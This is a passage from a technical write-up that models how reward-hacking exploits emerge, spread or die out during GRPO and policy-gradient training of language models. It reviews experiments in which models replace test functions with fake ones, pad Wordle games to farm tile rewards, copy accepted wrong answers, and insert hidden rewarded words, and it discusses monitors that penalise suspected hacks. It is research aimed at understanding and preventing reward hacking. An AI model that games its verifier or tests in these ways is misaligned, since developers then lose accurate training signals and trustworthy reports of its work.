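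The choice of equation also affects predictions about an exploit that passes exactly as often as honest answers. According to *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, GRPO on average preserves the proportions among responses that pass, so which one remains depends only on drift. Rad and colleagues find that the response that starts out most common wins, because an ordinary policy gradient reinforces common responses more often. In that case, a rare exploit would lose to a more common, equally rewarded honest answer even without bad luck.

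### What replaces extinction

No finite change in the logits makes p exactly zero. Some sampling settings can make it zero by excluding all but the most probable tokens. An exploit that depends on an excluded token cannot appear until training raises that token's probability again. If the exploit doesn't depend on an excluded token, the practical question is whether it appears before the run ends.

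In simple cases, a training run that lasted forever would converge to the response with the highest reward. Mei and colleagues proved in 2024 that softmax policy gradient converges to the best option at any constant learning rate if each option has its own logit. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this result to options that share features, under certain conditions on those features. An exploit is the best option on a problem if it always passes and honest attempts sometimes fail.

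But eventual convergence can take an extremely long time. *Small steps no more* (2025) describes how the policy can get stuck when an inferior option has nearly all the probability, because the gradient is then tiny. A large learning rate makes this more likely by quickly raising one option's logit. An earlier guarantee required very small steps to avoid the problem, with a learning rate below about 0.00007 in an example with four options.

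*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) indicates how long the delay can be. Its upper bound on the average shortfall in reward after t steps is C/t, where C is inversely proportional to the mean square of the lowest probability of choosing the best option during learning. If that probability is ten times lower, the bound is 100 times larger.

This could make an exploit disappear from a run. Suppose an exploit starts with a share of 0.0001, the batch size is 256, and reinforcing honest answers lowers the exploit's log-odds by 0.03 per step. Over 200 steps, the expected number of exploit rollouts is about 0.86, so there is a 42% chance that none appears. If the share stayed constant, that chance would be only 0.6%. By step 200, the share would have fallen to about 0.00000025. At that share, the next exploit rollout would take another 16,000 steps on average.

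Even if the exploit appears in a run, it might not change the outcome. If each rewarded exploit adds 0.02 to the log-odds, one offsets less than a single step of decline. The exploit needs 1.5 rewarded rollouts per step, or a share of about 0.6%, to stay equally common. Below this share it becomes rarer on average, and above it the exploit spreads. This threshold is similar to the 1/s copies that a genetic variant needs, but it comes from competition with other responses instead of chance drift.

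The threshold can fall during training, because honest answers lower the exploit's probability less once few failures remain. An exploit with a small remaining probability might then spread, which an extinct variant cannot do.

Some training recipes also pull the policy back towards the original model with a KL penalty, which grows as the two models' probabilities diverge. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the penalty pulls the log-odds back at a rate proportional to their distance from the original value. If the pull is 0.01 per step for each unit of distance, a steady decline of 0.03 per step stops once the log-odds have fallen by 3, which leaves the exploit's share at a twentieth of its starting value. In the example, the mean wait for an exploit rollout would level off at about 780 steps. For a rare exploit, the penalty acts rather like immigration, which keeps bringing a variant back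 into a population.

### Rare correct answers at different group sizes

Researchers have studied the loss of rare responses mainly because they want models to keep producing varied correct solutions. Their results are also relevant to exploits, since GRPO treats an exploit that passes the verifier as a correct answer.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare kind of correct answer. If μ is the overall pass rate and τ the share of the rare correct answers, the probability for a group of G rollouts is

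$$(1-\tau)^G - (\mu-\tau)^G - (1-\mu)^G$$

The first term is the probability that no rollout is one of the rare answers. The other two subtract the groups in which all rollouts pass or all fail, which leave the policy unchanged. Suppose half of all responses pass and 5% of all responses are rare answers. The probability is then 45% for a group of 2, 66% for a group of 8 and 19% for a group of 32. Medium-sized groups are the most likely to reinforce other answers without containing a rare one, because small groups often have all equal rewards and large groups usually contain a rare answer.

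This cannot happen if an exploit is the only way to pass a problem, because any group with both passes and failures must then contain the exploit. The risk applies to exploits on problems that the model sometimes solves honestly.

Plyusov and colleagues also work out what happens to correct answers missing from a sample. When the rewards in the sample are positive overall, in their formula, the logits of these answers fall. This direct drop is proportional to the answer's own probability, so it is small for a rare answer. The rising logits of the correct answers in the sample can have a larger effect, because they take probability from all other answers. The total probability of a correct answer can therefore rise while the probability of the missing ones falls.

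They checked this in a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of the correct responses increased at every group size. They also measured how much of the correct responses' initial probability belonged to responses that had not become less likely. This share was high for small and very large groups but fell sharply for medium-sized ones. With groups of 131,072, it stayed close to 100%.

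The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using five group sizes. They measured how often the model solved a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded. For correct solutions that were rare in the original model, they also measured the rise in negative log-likelihood, which shows how much less probable those solutions had become.

| Group size | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts | Rise in negative log-likelihood of rare solutions |
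|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

Single-attempt accuracy rose steadily with group size, but the rare solutions lost the most probability with groups of 8. On other kinds of tasks, success within 256 attempts was 67.3% with groups of 2, fell to about 56% with groups of 8 and 16, and rose to 61.7% with groups of 32.

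Plyusov and colleagues attribute the good result for groups of 2 to the many groups that have no effect, which leave the policy closer to the original. This may not be the whole explanation, because the policy had clearly changed: single-attempt accuracy was 10.9% before training and rose almost as much with groups of 2 as with groups of 8. They also say that their formula describes one prompt at one moment and does not predict the worst group size for a language model. The measurements show that rare solutions became less probable but do not separate the average effect of competition from bad luck in sampling.

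In a maze experiment by the same researchers, some correct responses became nearly extinct during training. Each maze had only one accepted solution. Depending on group size, models trained with ordinary GRPO solved 66% to 76% of mazes in one attempt and 67% to 77% within 256 attempts. For most mazes not solved in one attempt, the correct path had become so improbable that 256 attempts did not find it.

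The proposed remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies the advantages in a group by a factor that shrinks as more of the group passes. With groups of 8, it raised success within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, about the same as ordinary GRPO with groups of 32. The same weighting might also preserve rare exploits, since it weakens updates on the problems where honest answers displace them, but no one seems to have tested this.

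### Exploits that failed to emerge

An exploit may fail to take over by chance or for other reasons. The table lists the evidence that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Low supply | The run produces few or no rewarded exploit rollouts |
| Weak or negative selection | Exploits earn rewards, but their share stays flat or falls in every repetition |
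| Short training | The exploit's log-odds are still rising when the run ends |
| Chance loss | Identical runs all produce rewarded exploits, but the exploit spreads in only some of them |

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed attempt to produce hacking in Qwen3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and included hints that let the model deduce the exploits. They varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs gave the model feedback and a second attempt. The model learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked it to look for exploits.

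In the run shown, the gap between the flawed verifier's reward and a secure verifier's reward increased, but about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent hacks were honest solutions with bugs that incomplete tests had missed. Such a slow rise suggests weak selection, low supply or too little training. Chance loss explains it less well, because many variations of the training gave similar results.

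A second experiment suggests that a lack of inclination to hack held the models back more than a lack of ability. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen3-32B did so in less than 5%. That low rate may not hold for every Qwen3 model, since Qwen3-4B took up the fake test function within about 100 steps. The exploit and the prompt also matter.

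*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports seven failed attempts to make Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct exploit a flawed reward, and weak selection was the main suspected cause. In the word game Wordle, coloured tiles show which letters of a guess are right. The flawed rewards gave credit for tiles as well as, or instead of, a quick solution, so a player could exploit them by collecting tiles and delaying the solution. In the first four attempts, which used the average tile reward per turn, this exploit gained only about 0.03 to 0.04 over normal play. Some of these runs made the model better at solving the game.

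The sixth attempt gave more weight to yellow tiles, which mark letters in the wrong position, and added up the rewards from all turns. Delaying the solution could now earn about 1.2 more than solving the game quickly. The model already produced enough long games before training. In a sample of 200, games lasting six turns earned about 2.00 on average, compared with 1.06 for those lasting two. Between groups 60 and 80, the average game length rose to 5.4 and then 6.0 turns, and the reward rose too. By group 100, the average had fallen back to 3.75 turns and the exploit had disappeared.

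The longer games had apparently become common before they disappeared, so this does not look like the loss of a rare variant. Part of the swing may have come from word difficulty rather than learning, since each training group consisted of eight games with the same secret word and a difficult word could lengthen all of them. The seventh attempt had no KL penalty and the exploit still did not last, so the penalty was not the only obstacle. This result gives little information about luck, however. Even if the last two attempts had been identical, two failures would be compatible at 95% confidence with a takeover probability as high as 78%.

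Low supply is easiest to see in an arithmetic experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The grader accepted both the correct result and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. At first the model never gave the wrong result that the grader accepted, so training had no exploit to reinforce. The experimenter then put that result in the prompt as a hint, added an example of copying it, and made the problems harder. The hacking rate rose from 0 to 100% in about five steps. These changes increased supply, but the harder problems also strengthened selection by making honest attempts fail more often.

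In a further run, the grader also required several lines of working, so copying the hint alone no longer earned a reward. The hacking rate reached 6% once, then fell back to zero, while accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. This comes closer to an exploit that appears and is then lost. But this was only one run, and honest reasoning was also earning rewards and was far more common, so competition could explain the loss without chance.

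Low supply also explains why exploits did not become common in the run by Lyu and colleagues without planted exploits. Even if all five of its worthless answers earned a reward, that is at most about 2% of the number that came before hacking in their other runs. Each reward would have made the exploits only slightly more likely, so five were too few to make them common, even without bad luck.

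## How long does an exploit take to spread, and does the time grow with log N?

A favoured variant that starts as one copy among N individuals takes about (1/s) ln N generations to reach half the population, so a tenfold larger population adds little to the time. A policy has no population size, but one copy among N individuals is a share of 1/N, so 1/p0 can replace N, where p0 is the exploit's initial share. An exploit with a p0 of 0.0001 starts at the same share as a single mutant in a population of 10,000.

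The time for the exploit to reach a share of one half grows with the logarithm of 1/p0 only if s stays constant as the exploit spreads. Under a plain policy gradient, s rises with the exploit share, and the time grows roughly in proportion to 1/p0. Under GRPO, the growth rate is between these two and depends on the group size.

The formulas below describe the average update and leave out random variation. They assume that the exploit always passes and that the model's other responses to the same prompts fail.

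### Constant selection

As with standing variation, the time to one half is

$$T = \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0} \approx \frac{1}{s}\ln\frac{1}{p_0}$$

With s = 0.1, an exploit that starts at a 1% share reaches 50% in 46 steps, and one that starts at 0.01% takes 92. Each tenfold reduction in the starting share adds 23 steps.

### A plain policy gradient

Under a plain softmax policy gradient with a constant advantage gap A between exploits and other responses, the exploit share grows at the rate ηAp²(1 − p)². Dividing by p²(1 − p)² and integrating from p0 to one half gives

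$$T = \frac{1}{\eta A}\left[\frac{1-2p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\eta A\,p_0}$$

For a rare exploit the first term dominates, so an exploit that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as long.

If each rewarded exploit adds 0.02 to the log-odds, doubling the odds takes about 35 rewards, however rare the exploit is. With a starting share of 0.0001 and a batch of 256, collecting them takes nearly 1,000 steps. The next doubling needs the same number of rewards but takes half the time, because exploits now appear twice as often. The whole rise takes about 1,950 steps, and the first doubling takes up half of them.

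Competition from a good honest answer can make the rise take much longer still. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three options that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best option starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to the best one after 100 steps. When the best starts at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy first moves towards the second-best option and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. With only two kinds of response, starting at 1% instead of 5% would make the rise about four times as long.

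### GRPO with large groups

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which partly makes up for the exploit's rarity. In a very large group where only exploits pass, the advantage gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), and the exploit share p grows at the rate η(p(1 − p))^{3/2}.

Rad and colleagues solved this equation for the share of wrong answers under a verifier that makes no errors. That share falls along the curve

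$$p(t) = \frac12 + \frac12\,\frac{\varphi_0 - \eta t/2}{\sqrt{4 + (\varphi_0 - \eta t/2)^2}}, \qquad \varphi_0 = \frac{2p_0-1}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}}$$

An exploit that is the only way to pass rises along the same curve with the minus sign before ηt/2 changed to a plus. It reaches one half when ηt/2 equals −φ0, which gives

$$T = \frac{2}{\eta}\,\frac{1-2p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}} \approx \frac{2}{\eta\sqrt{p_0}}$$

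An exploit that is 100 times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long to spread. The curve is symmetrical, so going from 50% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%. Late in the rise, the share of other responses falls as 1/t², more slowly than the exponential fall under constant selection. Rad and colleagues found an even slower decline, as 1/t, when the verifier sometimes rejects the favoured response.

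They also extended the equation to several kinds of right and wrong answers, each with its own logit. For exploits, the extended equation multiplies the growth rate by the probability that two randomly chosen exploit rollouts take the same form plus the probability that two randomly chosen failures do. An exploit with ten equally common forms can therefore grow up to ten times more slowly at first than one with a single form.

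### Small groups bring back the 1/p0 law

Real groups often contain 8 or 16 rollouts, so a rare exploit is usually missing from them. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the average update for a group of any size. If k of the G rollouts pass, the size of the update is the standard deviation of the rewards, √(k(G − k))/G. Averaging over the possible values of k gives the rise in log-odds per step:

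$$s = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G-1}\binom{G}{k}p^k(1-p)^{G-k}\sqrt{k(G-k)}$$

When p is well below 1/G, only the term for k = 1 matters, and s is again about ηp√(G − 1). The time to one half is then

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{G-1}\;p_0}$$

The time again scales as 1/p0, where p0 is the exploit's initial share. Larger groups make a rare exploit rise faster, but this scaling holds until the group size G is comparable to 1/p0. At a share of 0.1%, for example, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no exploit.

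The table compares the laws, with learning rates chosen so that an exploit starting at 1% always takes 50 steps. The row for groups of 16 comes from integrating the full sum.

| Update rule | From 1% | From 0.1% | From 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant s | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 50 | 160 | 510 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 50 | 410 | 4,000 |
| Plain policy gradient | 50 | 470 | 4,600 |

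The square-root law also depends on the model never solving the problems honestly. If honest answers sometimes pass, the advantage gap is nearly constant while the exploit is rare, and the 1/p0 law applies even in large groups.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, follows the plain policy-gradient law at every exploit share p. With groups of size G, its average update is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G. At the same learning rate, ordinary GRPO with groups of 16 raises a rare exploit's share about four times as fast. Bay and Yearick saw a similar difference in a simulation with 6,000 problems, where GRPO made progress on the hardest ones and Dr. GRPO stalled.

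These are average times, and the early updates are noisy. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that an update from a group with one success depends on that single response.

### Conditions that restore the logarithm

Positive leakage, the effect by which learning correct answers also makes hacks more likely, gives a rare exploit a growth rate that doesn't depend on its share. If leakage contributes l per step and the exploit's own rewards contribute cp, the time for a rare exploit is about

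$$T \approx \frac{1}{l}\ln\left(1 + \frac{l}{c\,p_0}\right)$$

In the example with 0.02 per reward and a batch of 256, c is 5.12. Starting from a share of 0.0001, the rise would take about 185 steps with a leakage of 0.02 per step, instead of about 1,950 without it. In Moya and colleagues' equation, however, leakage fades as the verifier comes to accept nearly every response, so the logarithmic law holds only while the model is still learning to pass the verifier.

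The natural gradient also restores a constant s. In the proof by Barzdukas and colleagues, it raises each logit at a rate equal to that response's reward, so the log-odds of two responses change at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards. Rad and colleagues get the same result from an update that maximizes the advantage minus a penalty for KL divergence from the previous step's policy instead of the original model. Hennes and colleagues built a version for neural networks, Neural Replicator Dynamics, by changing one line of an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm so that the update bypasses the softmax.

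A method called DAPO can have a similar effect. It drops groups whose rewards are all equal and samples more to replace them. If an exploit is the only way to pass and is still rare, nearly every remaining group contains exactly one exploit and gives the same push, η√(G − 1)/G. The log-odds then rise at a constant rate per step, but each step requires more sampling. At an exploit share of 0.1%, the software would have to draw about 63 groups of 16 for each one it kept. The rate wouldn't stay constant if honest successes on other problems supplied enough mixed groups to fill the batch.

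Adam may help too, but it doesn't necessarily make s constant. Suppose one weight affects only the exploit, and most batches contain no exploit. The average gradient on that weight is proportional to p, but Adam divides by the gradient's root mean square, which is proportional to √p. The average step is therefore proportional to √p, which gives the square-root law. s becomes roughly constant only once most batches contain the exploit. In a real network, other responses also affect the same weights, and if they determine the root mean square, Adam doesn't compensate for the exploit's rarity at all.

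Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, applies similar reasoning to a different kind of training, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. In a simplified model, each problem has its own weight, which gets a gradient only when that problem is in the batch. Adam enlarges these infrequent updates, but only by a square-root factor. Ding's simulations with Adam agreed with the predicted scaling, but they are about when a model starts giving the same answer to every problem, and they don't show that s is constant for a rare exploit.

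*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that in ordinary language-model training, gradient descent learns infrequent words more slowly than frequent ones, and that Adam is less sensitive to this. But the frequency of a word in a fixed text doesn't change as the model learns it, whereas an exploit becomes more frequent as training reinforces it.

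### Planted words in a small model

These laws can be compared with measured takeovers from Prime Intellect's May 2026 experiments. The company trained Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Each run cost less than a dollar and took about half an hour.

Most prompts asked for a short text that met several conditions. One asked for five sentences on the benefits of exercise, all in lowercase, without commas and with the word "energy" at least twice, among other requirements. The visible reward measured how well the text met the conditions. The hidden reward was 1 if the text contained a word that the prompt never mentioned, such as "silver", and 0 otherwise. Training used a weighted average of the two rewards.

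Prime Intellect divides the rise of "silver" into a baseline phase, a fast ramp and "liftoff", when the share of responses containing the word passes one half and stays above it. Within a group, the hidden reward hardly varies during the baseline phase or once nearly all responses contain the word. In every run where hacking occurred, the variation peaked within two steps of liftoff, when the share was between 34% and 58%.

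The company describes liftoff as the moment when the hidden reward gives the strongest training signal. The variance of any yes-or-no reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes, so it is always highest at p = 1/2. The peak would therefore fall in much the same place under any of the laws, and it doesn't explain why the word spread.

### How the difficulty of the task changed the timing

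Changing the visible task altered the time to one half by a factor of two, with the same hidden word.

| Visible task | Visible reward during training | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every condition | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Meet only the easiest condition | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one condition | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
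| Average over seven conditions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible task was impossible or already solved. Prime Intellect attributes this to competition between the two rewards, with the visible task taking up most of the training signal while the model can still improve at it.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation could produce part of this effect. Suppose one response in a group of 16 contains the word. If all visible rewards are equal, the word's advantage gap is about 4.1, whatever weight the hidden reward has. If the visible rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the hidden reward has a weight of 0.2, the gap falls to about 2.1. These values are illustrative, because the company doesn't give the weight or the group size in its account. It also doesn't say whether the training divided by the standard deviation.

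The hidden word, "silver", spread more readily when the prompt banned the letter "v", even though the ban ruled out the word itself. The ban also excluded many ordinary words, which limited how much the visible reward could rise and made the hidden reward easier to improve than the visible one.

Instructions had mixed effects on when "silver" took off. In the 1B model, it took off at step 64 without a system message, at step 41 with a message telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 with one allowing it to optimize for any scoring pattern. In a 3B model, it took off at step 66 without a message and at step 53 with the ban, but did not take off within 100 steps with the permissive message. The company suggests that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "do not". There was apparently only one run per condition, so some of these differences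 may be no larger than those between repeated runs.

### Do the takeover times fit any of the laws?

To test starting rates, Prime Intellect used an open-ended prompt for a story about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. "Whisper" already appeared in 84% of stories. The other five words started below one half, and their times can be compared with the laws' predictions. In the next table, each law's constant is set so that "forgotten" takes the observed 11 steps. The predictions are calculated here from the published starting rates and were not reported by Prime Intellect.

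| Word | Starting share | Observed steps | Constant s | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 51 | 101 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 62 | 146 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 88 | 280 | 431 |

The time rises by a factor of 4.1 from "forgotten" to "copper". Constant selection predicts a factor of 2.3, the square-root law 5.7, GRPO with groups of 16 about 13, and a plain policy gradient about 20. (Using 1/p0 alone would give 25, but that approximation is poor at a share of 7.81%.) The square-root law comes closest overall, although constant selection fits "midnight" almost exactly.

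The company describes the relationship above 1% as logarithmic, with each doubling of the starting share saving three to five steps. Below 1%, the saving per doubling grows to about 12 steps between "copper" and "midnight" and more than 55 between "Tuesday" and "copper", although the company says the relationship flattens there because an early "search" phase takes up most of the time.

Most of the delay must have come after the first rewarded story, unless the true starting rate was far below the published 0.16%. At that rate, with batches of 128 stories, "Tuesday" should appear about once every five steps and has a 98% chance of appearing within 20. Yet only 47.7% of stories contained the word at step 100.

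That is possible, because the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story in 640. "Copper" would then have appeared in two, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04% to 1.1%. For any rate in that range, constant selection predicts a ratio of at most 3.2 between "copper" and "forgotten", and a plain policy gradient predicts at least 5.8. The observed ratio of 4.1 fits neither prediction, but a difference of 30 to 45% in how strongly training favoured the two words would close either gap.

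Such differences are likely. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as a copper key or copper-coloured leaves, and rewarding it barely changed how often the other words the company tracked appeared. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story the model wrote. "Iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. "Tuesday" may have spread slowly partly because the model had to learn a different kind of story to include it.

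Because "forgotten" took only 11 steps, small changes in that count also have a large effect on the ratio between "copper" and "forgotten". If the first five steps of each run had little effect, for instance because the learning rate was still increasing, excluding them would raise the ratio from 4.1 to 6.7. There was apparently only one run per word, so luck could have shifted any of the times.

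Other evidence points towards the 1/p0 law. In experiments by Lyu and colleagues with several planted exploits, the time until hacking began was almost inversely proportional to exposure. Those exploits competed with honest solutions to mathematics problems, which should keep the standard deviation of the reward nearly constant while an exploit is rare. The forest stories did not have to solve a problem, so the hidden word may have supplied most of the variation in reward, as the square-root law requires.

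The choice of law matters most for exploits rarer than any of these words. Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks spread slowly, but that no hack is too rare to spread. For a word with a starting share of 0.001%, the same calibration puts takeover at about 50 steps under constant selection, 1,100 under the square-root law and 66,000 under a plain policy gradient. Most runs would end long before 66,000 steps.

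A detailed record of a single run could help distinguish the laws without comparing different words. Suppose an exploit starts at a share of 0.09% and reaches one half at step 90, roughly as the fake test function did in Qwen3-4B. At step 50, its share would be about 4% under constant selection, 0.45% under the square-root law, and 0.2% under a plain policy gradient. With a batch of 256, those shares correspond to about eleven exploits per step, one per step, and one every other step. On a graph of the log-odds, constant selection gives a straight line, while the other two laws give curves that steepen as the exploit spreads.

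## How much does the onset vary between runs, and can it be predicted?

The takeover laws give an average time, but two runs with identical settings can reach onset (t50, when half of the rollouts use the exploit) at different steps because they draw different rollouts. Most of the difference should arise early, when exploit rollouts are rare. A batch with two exploit rollouts instead of one doubles the exploit's rewards for that step, while a batch with 102 instead of 100 increases them by only 2%.

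### The spread that sampling alone would cause

The earlier model with two kinds of response gives a rough, unpublished estimate of this spread.

Suppose that all of the exploit's growth comes from its own rewards. In a step with an expected Bp exploit rollouts, the log-odds rise by s on average, so each exploit rollout contributes s/(Bp). The actual number of exploit rollouts has a variance of about Bp, which gives the rise in log-odds a variance of Bp × (s/(Bp))², or s²/(Bp). A run that is ahead by some amount in log-odds is ahead in time by that amount divided by s. Dividing the variance by s² therefore gives the step's contribution to the variance of the onset, which is 1/(Bp). Adding up all the steps before onset gives

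$$\mathrm{Var}(t_{50}) \approx \sum_{t<t_{50}} \frac{1}{B\,p_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the average exploit share at step t. A step with an expected 0.25 exploit rollouts adds 4 to the variance, and a step with an expected 25 adds only 0.04.

The growth rate s cancels out, so the formula is the same for all three takeover laws. The laws still affect the result because they determine how long the exploit stays rare. The table gives the spread for a mean onset of T steps. The example uses Qwen3-4B's starting share of 0.09%, a batch of 256 and a mean onset at step 90.

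| Takeover law | Variance of the onset | Standard deviation in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant s | T / (B p0 ln(1/p0)) | 7 steps |
| GRPO, very large groups | T / (3 B p0) | 11 steps |
| Plain policy gradient | T / (2 B p0) | 14 steps |

Under each law, quadrupling the batch size halves the spread if the mean onset stays the same. A higher starting share also reduces the spread and usually makes the onset earlier.

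The wait for the first exploit rollout accounts for only part of the variation in onset between runs. In the example, this wait has a standard deviation of 4 to 5 steps, which accounts for about a third of the variance under constant selection and a tenth under a plain policy gradient. The rest comes from the timing of the next few dozen exploit rollouts, which may arrive close together or far apart.

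Once the exploit is common, repeated runs should follow nearly the same curve, shifted earlier or later. When the exploit's share is 5%, a batch of 256 contains about 13 exploit rollouts. Under constant selection, the share then takes another 38 steps to reach one half, and this time varies by only about one step between runs.

The real spread could be larger than the formula predicts. If only a few prompts allow the exploit, exploit rollouts arrive in clusters, which makes the early rewards more uneven. The formula also leaves out chance variation in the honest answers, which moves the exploit's log-odds. Competition from honest answers magnifies the effect of luck, too. If it cancels half of the growth from the exploit's rewards, each lucky batch puts the run twice as many steps ahead, so the standard deviation doubles for the same average curve. Near the point where gains and losses cancel,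 luck can determine whether the exploit spreads at all before training ends.

### Repeated runs in the LeetCode environment

The fake test function comes from an environment that several research groups now use. The environment has 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. *Steering RL Training* left out any problem that Qwen3-4B already solved in all 16 attempts, and the model initially solves about 20% of the rest. It answers without writing out any reasoning first. Passing the tests, real or fake, earns 3 points, and correctly formatted code earns another 0.5.

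*Steering RL Training* ran each setup with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix a run's random choices. If the standard deviation is 7 to 14 steps, three runs should span 13 to 24 steps on average. The range of 80 to 100 steps observed without a countermeasure fits the formula, but three runs are too few to test it. The researchers warn that runs varied a lot, especially with countermeasures, and that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion.

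The 80 to 100 steps also mark when exploit rollouts outnumbered correct ones, which can happen well before exploits make up half of all rollouts.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) continued this work with ten seeds per setup and 400 steps per run, again with batches of 256. The seeds changed both the order of the problems and the sampling, so differences between the runs reflect both.

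All ten runs without a countermeasure hacked on the standard problems. On an easier set of the same size, where the model started out solving 49%, only six of ten runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the number of runs that hacked about 9% of the time, but the delay is much stronger evidence of a difference between the sets (p < 0.001). Hacking was also less common on easier problems in runs where a monitor penalized suspected hacks.

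The model predicts a delay, because an exploit gains less under GRPO when more of its group passes honestly. The four runs without hacking are harder to explain. A 400-step run has 102,400 rollouts, and at a rate of 0.09%, about 92 would contain an exploit attempt. The lack of a first exploit therefore cannot be the reason, unless the rate was far lower on the easy problems. Lack of time is also a poor explanation, since extending the runs to 800 steps made little difference.

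Competition from honest solutions may have brought the exploit close to the point where chance determines whether it spreads. Each problem came up about six times in 400 steps, so the model had several opportunities to learn an honest solution and remove the exploit's advantage. This resembles the chance loss of a favoured variant, but the evidence is incomplete because Wong and colleagues do not report how many exploits earned rewards in the four runs, and the order of the problems differed between seeds.

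Another of their experiments shows that an exploit's growth does not depend only on its own rewards. They used the real tests to find every successful hack and remove it from the training batches, yet hacking still broke out in four of ten runs. Some responses solved the problem correctly and also replaced the test function. The researchers didn't count these as hacks, so they stayed in the batch, and rewarding them made the fake function more common. These responses are an example of the leakage in Moya and colleagues' equation, and they add growth and random variation that the formula above leaves out.

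### How SimHack simulates a run

Deng and colleagues built SimHack to predict the whole distribution of onset times for a planned run. Their 325 training runs cover 33 recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an order of prompts, and settings such as the learning rate. Most use the fake test function, and a smaller set uses a second loophole, in which a program passes by handling only the examples shown in the prompt.

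In place of a language model, SimHack stores the probabilities of three kinds of response to each problem: correct, hacking and other. It estimates their starting values by sampling the untrained model 1,024 times on each problem in the main environment. That is about a million responses, the number that 20 training runs of 200 steps would draw.

Each simulated step has two parts. First, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules for that step and draws the number of responses of each kind at random:

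$$\text{counts}_i \sim \text{Multinomial}(G,\, S_i)$$

Here $S_i$ holds the three probabilities for problem i, and G is the number of rollouts. This is the same kind of random draw that produces genetic drift in the Wright–Fisher model.

SimHack then gives each sampled response a GRPO-style advantage and updates the log-odds of a correct response and of a hack, both measured against "other". If Δ is the change in these log-odds since the start of training, the update without its smoothing term is

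$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. The additive term $b_t$ pushes the log-odds up or down directly, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the changes that have already built up. Both depend on which responses the simulator has just drawn.

A rewarded hack on one problem can raise the log-odds of hacking on all the others. SimHack gives each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how strongly it influences other problems and one for how strongly it responds to them, and learns both lists from real runs. Each step uses 16 of the 992 problems, so one pass through the set takes 62 steps. By step 90 the model has seen each problem only once or twice, so the exploit must transfer between problems, and a simulator without such links would miss most of what happens.

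The additive term resembles the policy-gradient model. When hacks are rare, it grows with the exploit share because it depends on the number of hacks in the batch. Correct responses can also raise the log-odds of hacking, which lets SimHack represent leakage.

### How accurate the predictions were

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, all with the problems in the same order. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the larger Qwen3-4B, without using any of that model's training runs, and simulated each recipe 100 times.

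They had ten real runs of each recipe to compare with. They repeatedly split these into two sets of five and measured how far the simulated median was from the median of one set. As a baseline, they used the other five real runs as the prediction.

| Recipe for Qwen3-4B | Median error of SimHack | Median error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
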